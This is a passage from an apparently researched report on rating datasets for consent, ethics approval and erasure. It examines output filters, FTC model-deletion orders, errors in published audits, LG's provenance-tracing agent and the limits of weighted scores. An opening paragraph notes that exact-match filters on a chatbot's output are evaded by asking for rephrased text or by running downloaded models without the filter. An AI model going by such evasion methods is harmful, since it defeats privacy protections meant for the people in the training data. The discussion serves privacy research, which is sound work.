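A developer can also block certain outputs without changing the weights. For example, a chatbot might refuse to answer questions about a particular person. This is quick and needs few resources, but the filter is only guaranteed to block the outputs it detects. Testers check a filter by trying many prompts, including misspellings and requests in other languages.

Filters that look for exact matches are easy to evade. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built one that blocked every verbatim copy of training text, then got around it by asking for the same text in a slightly different style. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the filter. For this reason, the EDPB accepts filters as evidence about what queries can extract, but notes that they may do nothing to prevent direct extraction from the model.

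Filters are also a poor way to correct an error. In 2024, a public figure complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT got their date of birth wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about that person.

A filter may still be the best available remedy while the developer prepares a new version of the model. The EDPB suggests letting people report memorised data and the prompt that produces it. The developer can then reproduce the problem, block the output, and test whether unlearning works. The member states' proposed GDPR amendment would also allow such blocking for incidental sensitive data that a company cannot delete.

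### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the model as well as the data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also combined millions of users' faces with faces from public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology.

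Everalbum had to delete the photographs of former users, face templates made without users' express consent, and any models it had developed with users' pictures. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC has since obtained similar orders against other companies:

| Year | Company | Source of the data | Models or algorithms to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | Children who used a diet app without parental consent | Any built with the children's data |
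| 2023 | Ring | Customers' home security videos | Any derived from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Faces of shoppers in its pharmacies | Any developed with the shoppers' pictures |
| 2024 | Avast | Users' web browsing | Any that its subsidiary Jumpshot had derived from the data |

In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built with Kakao Pay users' data, which had been transferred without their consent. The model estimated whether customers had enough money to cover their purchases.

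The FTC's orders to delete models do not depend on whether a model contains personal data, which is the question that Hamburg and its critics disagree on. The FTC did not have to show that Everalbum's models contained anybody's face, only that the company had built them with data it should not have used. Deleting the whole model also solves the technical problem of removing particular examples from it, because it removes all of them.

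But the FTC's orders to delete models are of little use to an individual. The FTC acted on behalf of Everalbum's users, whom the company had allegedly deceived. The people in the public datasets had no relationship with the company, and the order did not require it to delete models on their behalf. All the FTC orders were settlements, so a contested case could turn out differently. One person's pictures are also less likely to lead a regulator to demand the deletion of a model that millions of people use.

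European enforcement against developers of generative AI has been fragile. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The EDPB says authorities may order a developer to erase a model, but the developer would probably challenge the order in court as disproportionate.

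### A separate question about models

The erasure point in the three-point score does not cover trained models, and even the best removal facilities apply only to the dataset. FHIBE's withdrawal terms, for example, exclude software already derived from the pictures. BigCode trained its StarCoder model on version 1.2 of The Stack, so if a programmer asked for removal after February 2023, their code is still in that model's training data.

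A rubric should therefore include a separate criterion for what happens to trained models after records are removed from a dataset. Dataset makers can say what they will do with their own models and what terms they set for other users. Those terms could require users to exclude removed records from new training runs and to publish which version of the dataset each model used. Dataset makers cannot truthfully promise to remove the influence of someone's data from every existing model.

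A model's developer should state the erasure method, the deadline and the evidence that the data has been erased. Retraining and SISA should receive the most credit if an auditor can inspect the logs. Approximate unlearning should receive credit only if attempts to recover the data have been published, and a filter should count as a temporary measure. A developer that claims its model is anonymous should provide the evidence that the EDPB's test requires.

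The German company could at least tell the teacher that its current age estimator was trained on her pictures, that the next version will not be, and when it will withdraw the current one.

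## How assessors find out whether a criterion is met

An outside rater usually cannot check whether the German company really deleted the teacher's pictures. The rater reads what the company has published about deletion and turns it into a number. That number depends on what the dataset's makers did, what they wrote down, what the rater found and what the rater recorded. An error can enter between any two of these:

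| Link | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From practice to document | The document describes something the makers did not do | DukeMTMC's makers had ethics approval but departed from the approved plan |
| From document to rater | The rater misses a statement | CheXpert's ethics approval |
| From statement to answer | The rater applies a statement to the wrong people | Possibly the 10k US Adult Faces Database |
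| From answer to published score | Someone writes down the wrong value | Labeled Faces in the Wild has two different scores for the same area |

### The approval that earned CheXpert nothing

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Mittal and colleagues gave it 0 for compliance, which means their raters gave it no credit for ethics approval, consent or a way to erase data. The passage on data collection in *CheXpert* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, names the hospital and gives the dates of the scans but does not name an ethics board.

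*SHAMSUL* (2023), a study of methods for explaining the predictions of X-ray models, reports that the hospital's IRB approved the CheXpert dataset and that patients' individual consent was waived because the data were de-identified. The hospital's general policy is to tell patients that it may share data for research, but nobody notified them about this dataset. Patients can opt out of future research but cannot have their scans removed from CheXpert.

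These details follow the order of the questions in a datasheet, so they probably come from *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021), a datasheet for CheXpert co-written by some of the dataset's makers. It was more than a year old when Mittal's raters were visiting dataset web pages in January 2023, and it was easy to find because *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists it beside the original paper and the project's web page. But the raters searched only each dataset's paper, web page and GitHub page, and a datasheet published separately two years later arguably doesn't count as any of these.

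If the approval were counted, CheXpert's compliance score would be 1. Its combined score would rise from 0.3243 to 0.4355, moving it from sixth to first among the eight X-ray datasets in the audit.

The COVID-19 Image Data Collection also scored 0 for compliance, although its GitHub page lists the project's approval by the University of Montreal's ethics committee, with a reference number. The raters may have overlooked this or decided that the approval did not cover images taken from other people's publications. They published only total scores, so readers cannot tell why they gave a 0.

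Later records can add new mistakes. In a catalogue of the Radiological Society of North America, the entry for a sample of CheXpert, *CheXpert chest radiograph dataset sample* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2025), lists the work as exempt from ethical review because it analysed public secondary data. That was true of a later study that reused the scans, but a rater who relied on the entry would conclude that no board had approved the original collection.

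### Whether silence should count as zero

A good legal argument supports the raters' rule. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance, and Article 7(1) requires them to prove consent. A buyer who has seen no evidence of consent cannot safely rely on it. The rule also lets anyone repeat the audit without access to private files and gives dataset makers a reason to publish what they did.

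However, the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show its evidence to an authority, not to publish it. The scoring rule also penalizes only missing statements, so an unsupported claim of consent still earns the full point.

A rubric could avoid much of this by adding a third answer, "not stated", and reporting a range. A rater who had read only the data collection passage in CheXpert's paper would give the dataset 0 to 3. After reading the details in *SHAMSUL*, the same rater could narrow this to 1. A buyer who sees a range of 0 to 3 knows to write to the makers, whereas a buyer who sees a 0 might assume there is nothing to ask about. Nobody can convert the 31 zeros in the 2024 audit into ranges without repeating the work, because the published scores do not separate a stated "no" from silence.

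### Points that may be undeserved

Three of the four datasets that scored 2 for compliance consist of pictures from the web: the 10k US Adult Faces Database, LAOFIW and the Indian Institute of Science's face dataset. To reach 2, each must have received credit either for consent or for both ethics approval and an erasure facility. The makers of a web collection would not usually have asked everyone in it for consent.

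Two of these datasets come from psychology papers, one on why some faces are more memorable than others and the other on telling northern from southern Indians by their faces. Such papers normally report that an ethics board approved the experiment and that the participants gave informed consent. But the participants are the volunteers who looked at the faces, and a rater who searches the paper for "consent" could easily think the people in the pictures gave it.

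This is only a suspicion. If it were correct for both of the Indian dataset's points, the dataset's combined score would fall from 0.5705 to 0.3483, and it would no longer be the second-best dataset in the audit. Raters could prevent such doubts by copying out the sentence that supports each point and noting whom it describes.

### What a "yes" means in TEDI

TEDI, Sony AI's set of 143 questions, covers only a dataset's documentation. Hutiri and colleagues warn that a "yes" answer, even one with evidence or justification, describes the documentation and does not confirm that the dataset meets the relevant ethical standard.

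Hutiri and colleagues applied the questions to 114 datasets containing human voices, which can reveal a speaker's identity, health and mood. They took 77 datasets with more than ten citations each from Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to datasets, and found the rest through related papers and their own knowledge of the field. The sample therefore favours well-known datasets, whose documentation may be better than average.

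They did not publish answers to all 143 questions for every dataset. Instead, they grouped the questions into 20 categories and marked a category as covered if the documents satisfied any one of its questions. They call the result the most optimistic view of the documentation, and it is easy to see why from the categories that contain the three compliance criteria:

| Criterion | TEDI category | What else would be enough for a "yes" |
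|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent, nine questions | A mention that the makers removed people who had not consented |
| Ethics approval | Audit, two questions | A mention of any audit of the dataset |
| Erasure | Maintenance, three questions | Version numbers, or a plan for withdrawing the whole dataset |

A dataset with version numbers and no way to remove a recording would count as covered for maintenance. Despite this generous rule, very few datasets did. The results varied with how the makers had collected their main data:

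| Collection method | Share of datasets | What the documents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped from the web | 30% | Almost nothing ethical apart from licences |
| Derived from an existing dataset | 25% | Hardly any mention of privacy or consent |
| Collected directly from known people | 23% | Who was represented, in more than half. A few had an independent ethics review |
| Crowdsourced | 11% | Participants' control over the data and their pay, each in more than half |
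| Sampled from chosen material | 8% | Almost nothing ethical apart from licences |
| Proprietary | 7% | Less about where the data came from than in other groups |
| Synthetic | 2% | Almost nothing ethical apart from licences |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some makers combined methods. Licensing was the only ethical category covered by more than half of all the datasets, and a dataset needed only to have a licence to pass.

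This pattern makes sense because people who recruit speakers have to explain the project to them and usually pay them, so they have something to document. People who scrape data have no such contact with the speakers. When a dataset is derived from another, a failure to mention consent is weaker evidence that there was none. Many of the derived datasets in the sample are subsets of LibriVox, whose volunteers record audiobooks and release them for anyone to use. The makers of a subset may not mention consent even though every reader chose to publish the recordings. Few of the early readers, however, were probably thinking of speech recognition.

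Scraping is the most common way to build datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings. But volunteers recorded more than 30,000 hours for Common Voice, so collecting speech at that scale does not require scraping.

### Asking the dataset's owner

The person who made a dataset knows more about it than someone who only reads its documents, so Bahiru and colleagues sent their scorecard to dataset owners as a form with drop-down answers. Owners could not see how many points each answer carried until they submitted the form. This makes it a little harder to aim for a high score, although owners can still guess that "consent obtained" is worth more than "consent not obtained".

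The scorecard's score for the collection process, which covers consent and ethics review, runs from −1 to 1. In a test on four datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild scored 0.17, the hospital records in MIMIC-IV scored 0.33, a US dataset on about 26,000 people released from prison scored −0.08, and health records from Baylor College of Medicine scored 0.08. All four scores fall in the scorecard's lowest band.

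The published results contain errors. LFW's collection process scores 0.17 in the tables but −1.00 in the text, a score that would require the worst possible answer to every question. LFW's data dictionary also scored −1.00, so someone may have copied the wrong figure. MIMIC-IV's data dictionary scores 0.92 in one table and 0.82 in another. The four collection scores are all twelfths (2/12, 4/12, −1/12 and 1/12), but the published rubric for collection has only eleven items, so at least one item that affected the scores is missing from it.

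The scorecard for MIMIC-IV has the same problem as the one for CheXpert. It criticises the documentation for lacking detail on consent and ethical review. But MIMIC-IV's makers state that the ethics board of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital that supplied the records, waived the consent requirement and approved the sharing of the data. They could have published more about the board's reasons, but the scorecard leaves out the board's decisions entirely.

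### Experts and language models as raters

Neither Mittal and colleagues nor Hutiri and colleagues report how often two raters reached the same answer. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* gives some idea of how much this omission could matter, though its rubric, DataRubrics, doesn't cover consent, ethics approval or erasure. The rubric's ten dimensions include where the data came from, who annotated them and whether anyone checked the annotations.

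For each of 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024, one expert answered a rubric's questions and another reviewed the answers. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated papers with the same rubric. The expert and the model both had to give reasons and point to the passage that supported each answer. The team then used the model's output to recheck 100 of the human answers and judged 26 of them wrong, even though a second expert had approved them. Many of the errors concerned whether people or models had written the annotations.

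The result suggests that careful experts regularly miss details they have been asked to look for in papers. It is not evidence that the model was the better rater, because the model made similar mistakes. A sample of 100 also leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and whoever did the rechecking could see the model's answers, which may have swayed them.

If raters of the three-point score were right 74% of the time on each question, as in DataRubrics, and their errors were independent, they would get all three answers right for only about 41% of datasets (0.74³). The true figure is probably higher, because "did an ethics board approve this?" is an easier question than many in DataRubrics. Still, any audit that ranks datasets on one-point differences should have two people separately rate at least a sample and publish how often they agreed.

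The most useful part of DataRubrics for compliance is its requirement that raters give a passage for every answer, which lets a reader check a doubtful point in a minute. The rule would at least leave the COVID-19 dataset's score of zero open to correction, because anyone who found the sentence on GitHub could show that the rater had no passage to support the score.

### Tracing a dataset's sources

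Sometimes a dataset's own documents don't show whether it meets a criterion. Researchers at LG, the South Korean electronics group, built an AI agent that traces a dataset back to its sources, described in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). The agent starts at the dataset's web page, looks for its licence terms and for the datasets, websites and AI models that went into it, and then repeats the search for each of those. It stops when it finds no further sources.

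The text dataset UltraFeedback has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. But the agent traced it to Common Crawl and to text generated by GPT-4, so it rated the dataset unsuitable for commercial use. In a survey of popular datasets and their sources, 2,852 datasets looked commercially usable from their own licences, but only 605 (21%) still did after the agent checked everything they were built from.

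To test the agent, five legal experts worked together to find the correct answers for 216 popular datasets. Kim and colleagues then compared these answers with those of the agent, of lawyers working alone, and of two general-purpose AI products from September 2024. They measured accuracy by dividing the number of correct items in an answer by the number of distinct items in that answer and the experts' answer combined. If a dataset has four sources and a lawyer finds three of them plus a wrong one, the lawyer's accuracy is 3/5, or 60%.

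| Rater | Sources | Licence terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG's agent | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyer working alone | 64.19% | 87.73% | 40 minutes | $207 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.00% | 39.81% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.24% | 22.22% | Not reported | Not reported |

The result is good evidence that an agent can beat a single lawyer at this search, but not that it would beat a panel, because a panel's answers were the standard for scoring. The poor results of the general-purpose products are out of date, because AI agents have become much better at long searches since 2024.

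The experiment did not test consent. LG's framework includes a question about whether data subjects consented, but Kim and colleagues leave it out of the published analysis because companies use it mainly for internal purposes. Consent would probably be harder to search for than licences, which have standard names. The agent examined 17,429 datasets, models and other items, but licence terms were available for only 8,072 of them, mainly because the information was missing from the web, according to a manual check.

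The method would still help assess consent if the original collection is documented. An agent that traced Racial Faces in the Wild to MS-Celeb-1M could warn a buyer that the photographs came from a withdrawn web collection, regardless of the description on the newer dataset's page.

### What evidence exists inside organisations

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that makers who publish no records keep better ones in private. Between April and December 2025, Wang, Groth and two colleagues interviewed 14 people in the EU who build or check machine learning systems. Ten worked with data in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four did legal and compliance work at audit firms.

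Many interviewees could not trace data from its source to a finished model. One said that to do so they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". Teams kept documentation in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis, and discovered during audits that the versions disagreed. One engineer's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only after something had gone wrong.

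Part of the problem was their software, which recorded that someone had changed a dataset but not why, and did not store the purpose of the data, the legal basis or how long the team could keep them. People who later had to justify a field in a model had to reconstruct the reasons by hand. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language.

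Deletion was especially difficult. Teams could remove a person's record from the main table, but traces stayed in older copies, extracts and values that other software had calculated from it. An organisation could therefore tell a requester in good faith, but wrongly, that it had deleted everything.

The interviewers also asked what the interviewees' teams would do with a promising dataset of unclear origin. Several interviewees said they would block it until they knew its legal basis. One admitted that the team might first run experiments to see whether the dataset helped. If it did, the team would have a reason not to look too closely at where it came from.

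The interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, because they covered fourteen people recruited largely through professional contacts. Most worked for large companies, which can afford better systems than a university laboratory that publishes a face dataset. The interviewees also had a reason to present their employers favourably, so the records may be worse than they described.

An organisation may give a rater a confident answer that it has reconstructed after the fact. Records made at the time, such as a dated form or an email from an ethics board, therefore deserve more weight than a summary written for the audit.

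### Evidence that would settle each criterion

An auditor with access to the makers' files could settle most disputed points:

| Criterion | Records to inspect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Every version of the form, and a log linking each record to a signed form, its date and any withdrawal | Choose records at random and trace each one to its form |
| Ethics approval | The board's letter, the approved protocol and any later changes | Compare the protocol with how the makers collected and released the data |
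| Erasure | The written procedure, past requests and the list of recipients | Send a request and check what disappears |

A consent audit gives stronger evidence when it checks more people. If an auditor looks for valid consent forms for n randomly chosen people and finds them all, the share of people in the dataset without one could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 checks with no missing forms, that limit is about 5%, or nearly 100 people in a dataset the size of FHIBE, which shows 1,981 people. After 300 such checks, it falls to about 1%, or 20 people.

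A signed form shows that someone agreed, but the auditor must also read it to see what they agreed to. If an ethics board waived consent, as for CheXpert, there will be no forms, so the auditor should record a waiver and inspect the board's reasons for it.

An approval letter should include the board's name, a date and a reference number so that the auditor can ask the board to confirm the approval. The protocol is just as important, because a genuine letter like Duke's does not show whether the researchers followed the protocol.

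To test erasure, an auditor needs a record that can be removed without objection. The dataset's makers could add a picture of a volunteer before a release, without telling the staff who handle erasure requests. The volunteer would later ask for its removal. The auditor would check how long the answer took, whether the picture was gone from the next release and from older ones, and whether people who had downloaded the dataset received a notice. If the dataset is already public, the auditor could instead ask someone who wants their picture removed to submit the request.

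A dataset's makers can publish the blank consent form, the approval letter, the protocol and the removal procedure. They should not publish the consent log, because it contains the names and signatures of people who may not be identifiable from the dataset itself. An independent auditor can inspect the log on the makers' premises and publish only the number of records checked and the number that had a valid form.

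Makers of older datasets may have lost their consent forms or never kept a log. The auditor should then record that the makers cannot prove consent, rather than that they never obtained it, because the people in the pictures may well have given it.

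## Weights, thresholds and gates in a compliance rating

Two auditors can agree on every fact about a dataset and still rate it differently if they combine the answers differently. The three-point score adds up three equal answers. *Compliance Rating Scheme* (Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri, 2025) turns six answers into a letter from G to A. Kim and colleagues at LG, whose agent traces datasets to their sources, use 18 criteria with different weights and sort the results into seven classes. MIDAS 2.0, the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR)'s draft system for health datasets, gives separate scores for quality and privacy risk (*Dataset Quality and Trust Framework (Technical Version)*, 2025).

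All four are at least partly *compensatory*, meaning a strong result on one criterion can make up for failure on another. LG's framework and MIDAS 2.0 also contain *gates*, which are criteria that a dataset must meet before any other points count.

| | Three-point score | Compliance Rating Scheme | LG's framework | MIDAS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | One point | Only as part of the opt-out criterion | 3% of the score, and a gate | Part of one domain out of 15 |
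| Ethics approval | One point | No criterion | No criterion | Part of the same domain |
| Erasure or correction | One point for either | One letter for removal on request | No criterion | A contact for withdrawal requests, in the same domain |
| Method | Equal sum | One letter per criterion | Weighted sum with caps | Equal sum, then a table of release rules |

### Six criteria and seven letters

In the Compliance Rating Scheme, every dataset starts at G and rises one letter for each criterion it meets:

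- The makers publish their code, or describe the collection and processing in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
- The dataset respects the licence and permitted uses in each item's metadata.
- The makers flag items whose metadata do not settle what is permitted.
- Authors who did not consent can ask the makers to remove their items.
- A dated log records every change.
- The makers add the dataset's source and a retention period to each item's metadata.

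A dataset meets the criteria on licences, flags and retention only if every item passes. One photograph used against its licence therefore lowers the rating of a million-picture dataset by a whole letter. The dataset can still get a B if it meets the other five criteria, so the scheme is compensatory between criteria even though it is strict within each one.

Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri rated four datasets:

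| Dataset | Contents | Criteria met | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM People | AI-generated videos based on people who consented | 5 | B |
| SOD4SB | 39,070 photographs of birds, taken by the dataset's makers | 4 | C |
| MS COCO | More than 300,000 pictures from Flickr | 1 | F |
| TikTok Dataset | 300 dance videos from TikTok | 0 | G |

The bird photographs rank below the videos of people only because the makers of the photographs kept no log of changes. A buyer might mistake the lower rank for a sign of greater legal risk.

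The opt-out criterion covers authors rather than the people in the pictures. Lapine appears in her clinical photographs but did not take them, so a dataset could meet this criterion without letting her remove them.

### LG's weights

Sixteen of LG's 18 criteria have weights, which add up to 100%. A rater scores each weighted criterion from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. One of the other two criteria limits the possible classes according to the dataset's licence. The other records the licence type and doesn't affect the score.

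The heaviest weight, 15%, goes to the risk of disputes over what a model produces. Permission to modify the data has a weight of 10%, the presence of personal data 9% and consent 3%. The company's guide, LG AI Research's *Data Compliance*, gives these classes:

| Class | Score | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | 4.90 | Risk free |
| A-2 | 4.57 | Low |
| A-3 | 4.22 | Low |
| B-1 | 3.73 | Moderate |
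| B-2 | 3.51 | Moderate |
| C-1 | 3.18 | High |
| C-2 | No minimum | High |

The scores are minimums. Kim and colleagues put the text dataset UltraFeedback, which scored 4.51 on its own terms, in A-3.

Suppose a dataset explicitly contains personal data, nobody in it consented, and it gets full marks for everything else. It scores 1 instead of 5 on two criteria:

5 − (0.09 × 4) − (0.03 × 4) = 4.52

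The dataset's score of 4.52 alone would place it in A-3, which LG labels low risk. Consent from everyone would raise the score by only 0.12, to 4.64, while a licence that forbids all changes to the data lowers a score by 0.40.

### LG's caps

Kim and colleagues also set caps that override the class given by the weights. A dataset cannot be rated above C-2 if it contains or very probably contains personal data, or if it uses personal data without consent. The example therefore falls from A-3 to class C, the lowest class, which Kim and colleagues consider unusable for any purpose, including AI training.

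The caps correct the low weight for consent but create other problems:

| Personal data | Consent | Score | Class by score | Class after caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly included | No | 4.52 | A-3 | C-2 |
| Explicitly included | Yes | 4.64 | A-2 | C-2 |
| Included, with a plan to pseudonymise | No | 4.73 | A-2 | C-2 |
| Included, with a plan to pseudonymise | Yes | 4.85 | A-2 | A-2 |
| Included, with a plan to anonymise | Not needed | 5.00 | A-1 | A-1 |

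Consent does not change the final class if the company intends to train on the personal data unaltered. Casual Conversations, whose participants all agreed to help improve AI, would be in the same class as a scraped collection of faces. The caps also apply regardless of any other legal basis. LG AI Research acknowledges that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training, but gives a dataset that relies on them 1 out of 5 for consent, because a company that scrapes data cannot easily show that it collected every item lawfully.

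A plan to anonymise the data gets full marks even if no one has carried it out yet. A rater who does not know whether a dataset contains personal data gives it a 4, which avoids the cap for personal data. If the rater then finds people's names, the score for that criterion drops to 1 and the class to C-2. LG's rule therefore gives a company that wants a good rating a reason not to check for personal data. The audit of 60 datasets, by contrast, gives no points when information is missing.

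The two rubrics also differ on whom they protect. The three-point score gives a point to a dataset that provides a way to have data erased. In LG's framework, an irrevocable data licence scores 5 and one that the rights holder can revoke at will scores 3. That makes sense for a company worried about losing its training data, but it could lower the score of a dataset that lets contributors withdraw their pictures.

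The public ratings are harder to check. They leave out three criteria, including consent, that together carry 11% of the weight. If the other weights were unchanged, the maximum score would be 4.45, but UltraFeedback scored 4.51, so LG must either rescale the weights or fill in marks for the missing criteria. *About NEXUS*, LG AI Research's description of the public ratings database, refers only to a "proprietary formula".

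### Quality and privacy risk in MIDAS 2.0

In MIDAS 2.0, a national assessment centre scores a health dataset from 0 to 4 in each of 15 domains. The quality index is the total score as a percentage of the maximum. All domains count equally, from label quality to the energy used for storage and computing.

Consent and ethics approval share a domain called ethical and social accountability. A dataset with no ethics documentation scores 0 in that domain. If it gets full marks in every other domain, its index is 56/60, or 93.3, which earns a Platinum grade and the description "best-practice dataset". One of the 15 domains applies only to synthetic data. If that domain is excluded, the index is 52/56, or 92.9, which is still Platinum.

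ICMR's *Dataset Quality and Trust Framework (Lite Version)* (2025), the form that hospitals fill in first, prohibits anyone from releasing or analysing a dataset that scores 0 for ethics until someone has verified its compliance. But the scoring formula does not include this rule, so a hospital can offset a missing ethics approval with careful energy accounting.

The privacy-risk score works more like a gate. For ordinary tables of patient records, an assessor takes the highest probability that someone could identify a person and multiplies it by 100, then by 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on how sensitive the data are. ICMR's example is a mental-health registry in which every patient shares their age, region and similar details with at least four others. The highest probability is 1/5, so the score is 20 × 1.5 = 30, a moderate risk.

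A table then combines this score with the quality grade. A Platinum dataset with moderate risk qualifies for controlled access. If the smallest group in the registry had only two patients, the score would be 50 × 1.5 = 75, and access would be restricted whatever the quality grade. But the table allows open or controlled release of the Platinum dataset that has no ethics approval if its privacy risk is low. ICMR could fix this by checking the ethics score before using the table.

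The grades also have gaps. A dataset with 53 points out of 56 scores 94.6, which falls between Platinum (85 to 94) and Diamond (95 and above). ICMR may correct this, since MIDAS 2.0 is a draft for expert review. Experts use the review form, ICMR's *Delphi Sheet (Technical and Lite Versions)* (2025), to assess whether each domain is clear, relevant, reproducible and supported by evidence, but not how much each one should count.

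*SciHorizon* (2025), which rates scientific datasets for use in AI, had ten data governance experts review its scores over several anonymous rounds, in which they could propose changes to the compliance weights. This is better than leaving the weights to a rubric's designers, but agreement among experts does not show that the resulting scores match legal judgements. Testing that would require many cases that lawyers had already decided. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes such a collection, consisting of complete AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not, and notes that few comparable benchmarks exist.

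### Two points unlawful, no points lawful

Two invented datasets show how far a sum can diverge from the law.

An Austrian company scrapes 500,000 portraits and converts them into face recognition templates. A commercial ethics board approves the project, and the company deletes anyone's data on request. Nobody consented, and the company has no other legal basis and no exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Its dataset is unlawful but scores 2 out of 3, because it meets the criteria for ethics approval and erasure.

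A Danish railway publishes the number of passengers at each station every hour, so that others can train models to predict crowding. It rounds the figures and removes small counts, and nobody can identify a passenger from them. No ethics board reviewed the dataset, no passenger consented, and the railway cannot remove anyone because no entry belongs to a particular person. The dataset therefore scores 0 out of 3, but it is lawful under the GDPR because it contains no personal data. The railway did need a legal basis for processing the ticket records it counted.

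For a particular controller and use, the GDPR's test has roughly this form:

Lawful = no personal data, OR (valid legal basis AND (no special category data OR an Article 9 exception) AND remaining duties met)

Conditions joined by "and" are gates, so a dataset must meet all of them. Where conditions are joined by "or", meeting one is enough. Consent is one way to obtain a legal basis, and erasure is one of the remaining duties. Ethics approval is not among the conditions. None of the three criteria in the score is sufficient for a dataset that contains personal data, and none is always necessary.

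*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025), which proposes ways to measure the risks of AI systems, recommends a similar order. An assessor first identifies any personal data. If training requires the data, the audit should focus on the legal basis for using it.

### Why weights cannot reproduce the test

No formula based only on approval, consent and erasure can reproduce this test. The railway's counts score 0 on all three criteria, and a scraped face dataset with no legal basis and no safeguards would too, so any such formula would give both the same result.

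Asking better questions helps. If a lawyer has already settled each part of the test, these points reproduce it with a pass mark of 5:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 5 |
| Valid legal basis | 2 |
| Remaining duties met | 2 |
| No special category data | 1 |
| An Article 9 exception | 1 |

A dataset with personal data cannot reach 5 without a legal basis, because the other answers are worth only 4 points in total. The points therefore act as gates, and a designer has to know the legal rule to choose them. A dataset that scores 4 is no closer to being lawful than one that scores 2.

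Even this approach fails once the questions become more practical. "No personal data" combines at least two checks: whether the makers removed direct identifiers such as names, and whether anyone could identify a person from the rest. Suppose a rubric scores these separately, and consider four datasets without special category data:

| Dataset | Names removed | Nobody identifiable from the rest | Legal basis | Remaining duties met | Lawful |
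|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| X | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Let n, r, b and d be the points for the four answers in order, and t the pass mark. The rubric must pass W and X and fail Y and Z:

- W: n + r ≥ t
- X: b + d ≥ t
- Y: n + b < t
- Z: r + d < t

Adding the first two lines gives n + r + b + d ≥ 2t, but adding the last two gives n + r + b + d < 2t, so no combination of weights and pass mark classifies all four datasets correctly. Adding criteria or adjusting the weights does not solve the problem as long as the law offers alternative routes that each require several conditions.

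### Merged datasets

Many datasets combine older ones, so a rubric also needs a rule for passing scores on. Suppose a developer merges MORPH, which probably earned its compliance point for ethics approval, with UTKFace, which earned its point for erasure. Both scored 1:

| Rule | Score of the merged dataset |
|---|---|
| Average of the two totals | 1 |
| Lower of the two totals | 1 |
| Lower answer on each criterion, added up | 0 |
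| Higher answer on each criterion, added up | 2 |

Only the third rule describes the whole merged dataset, since neither the ethics approval nor the removal offer covers everyone in it. A careless rater could easily apply the fourth rule by finding the approval in one set of documents and the offer in the other.

Kim and colleagues take the lowest score on each criterion across a dataset and all its sources, then apply the weights. The result can be lower than the score of any single source. For example, if one source forbids modification, another is the subject of a major lawsuit, and both get full marks on every other criterion, each scores 4.60 and falls in A-2. A dataset that merges them scores 4.20 and falls in B-1.

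This rule changed many of LG's ratings. Of the 5,534 datasets and other items built from other sources, 728 were rated C-2 based on their own terms alone, and 3,705 were rated C-2 after Kim and colleagues included the sources.

An average would hide violations that affect only a small part of a dataset. If a developer adds 10,000 unlawfully obtained patient photographs to 990,000 pictures of furniture, 99% of the merged dataset is unobjectionable, but the patients are no better protected than before. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on inseparable mixtures of sensitive and ordinary data is also more consistent with using the lowest score than with using an average.

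Using the lowest score as the overall rating can be too harsh if the developer can easily remove the patient photographs. It also penalises honesty, because each source that the makers disclose can lower the rating but never raise it. LG's framework reduces the advantage of withholding details by treating a vague description, such as books gathered from websites, as a sign that the makers copied protected works. Makers who mention no sources could still benefit. A rating should therefore list its components and their scores, so that a buyer can see which one lowered it.

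Software can also pass on the rules themselves instead of scores. *An Automated Framework for Supporting Data-Governance Rule Compliance in Decentralized MIMO Contexts* (2021) introduces Dr.Aid, which writes data-use rules in formal logic and works out which still apply after researchers combine or change the data. Its developers evaluated it on records from cyclone tracking and earthquake research. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes a tool that traces licence obligations through fine-tuned, merged or compressed models and marks each problem as a warning or an error. Its developers present the results as indications of risk rather than legal rulings.

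Either approach can keep a condition such as "evaluation only" attached to FHIBE's photographs after datasets are merged, whereas the next user could not learn of the condition from a score of 4.2. This depends on reliable records. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) calls for a common structured format, so that software can infer the properties of a combined dataset from those of its parts.

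### A date, a jurisdiction and a use

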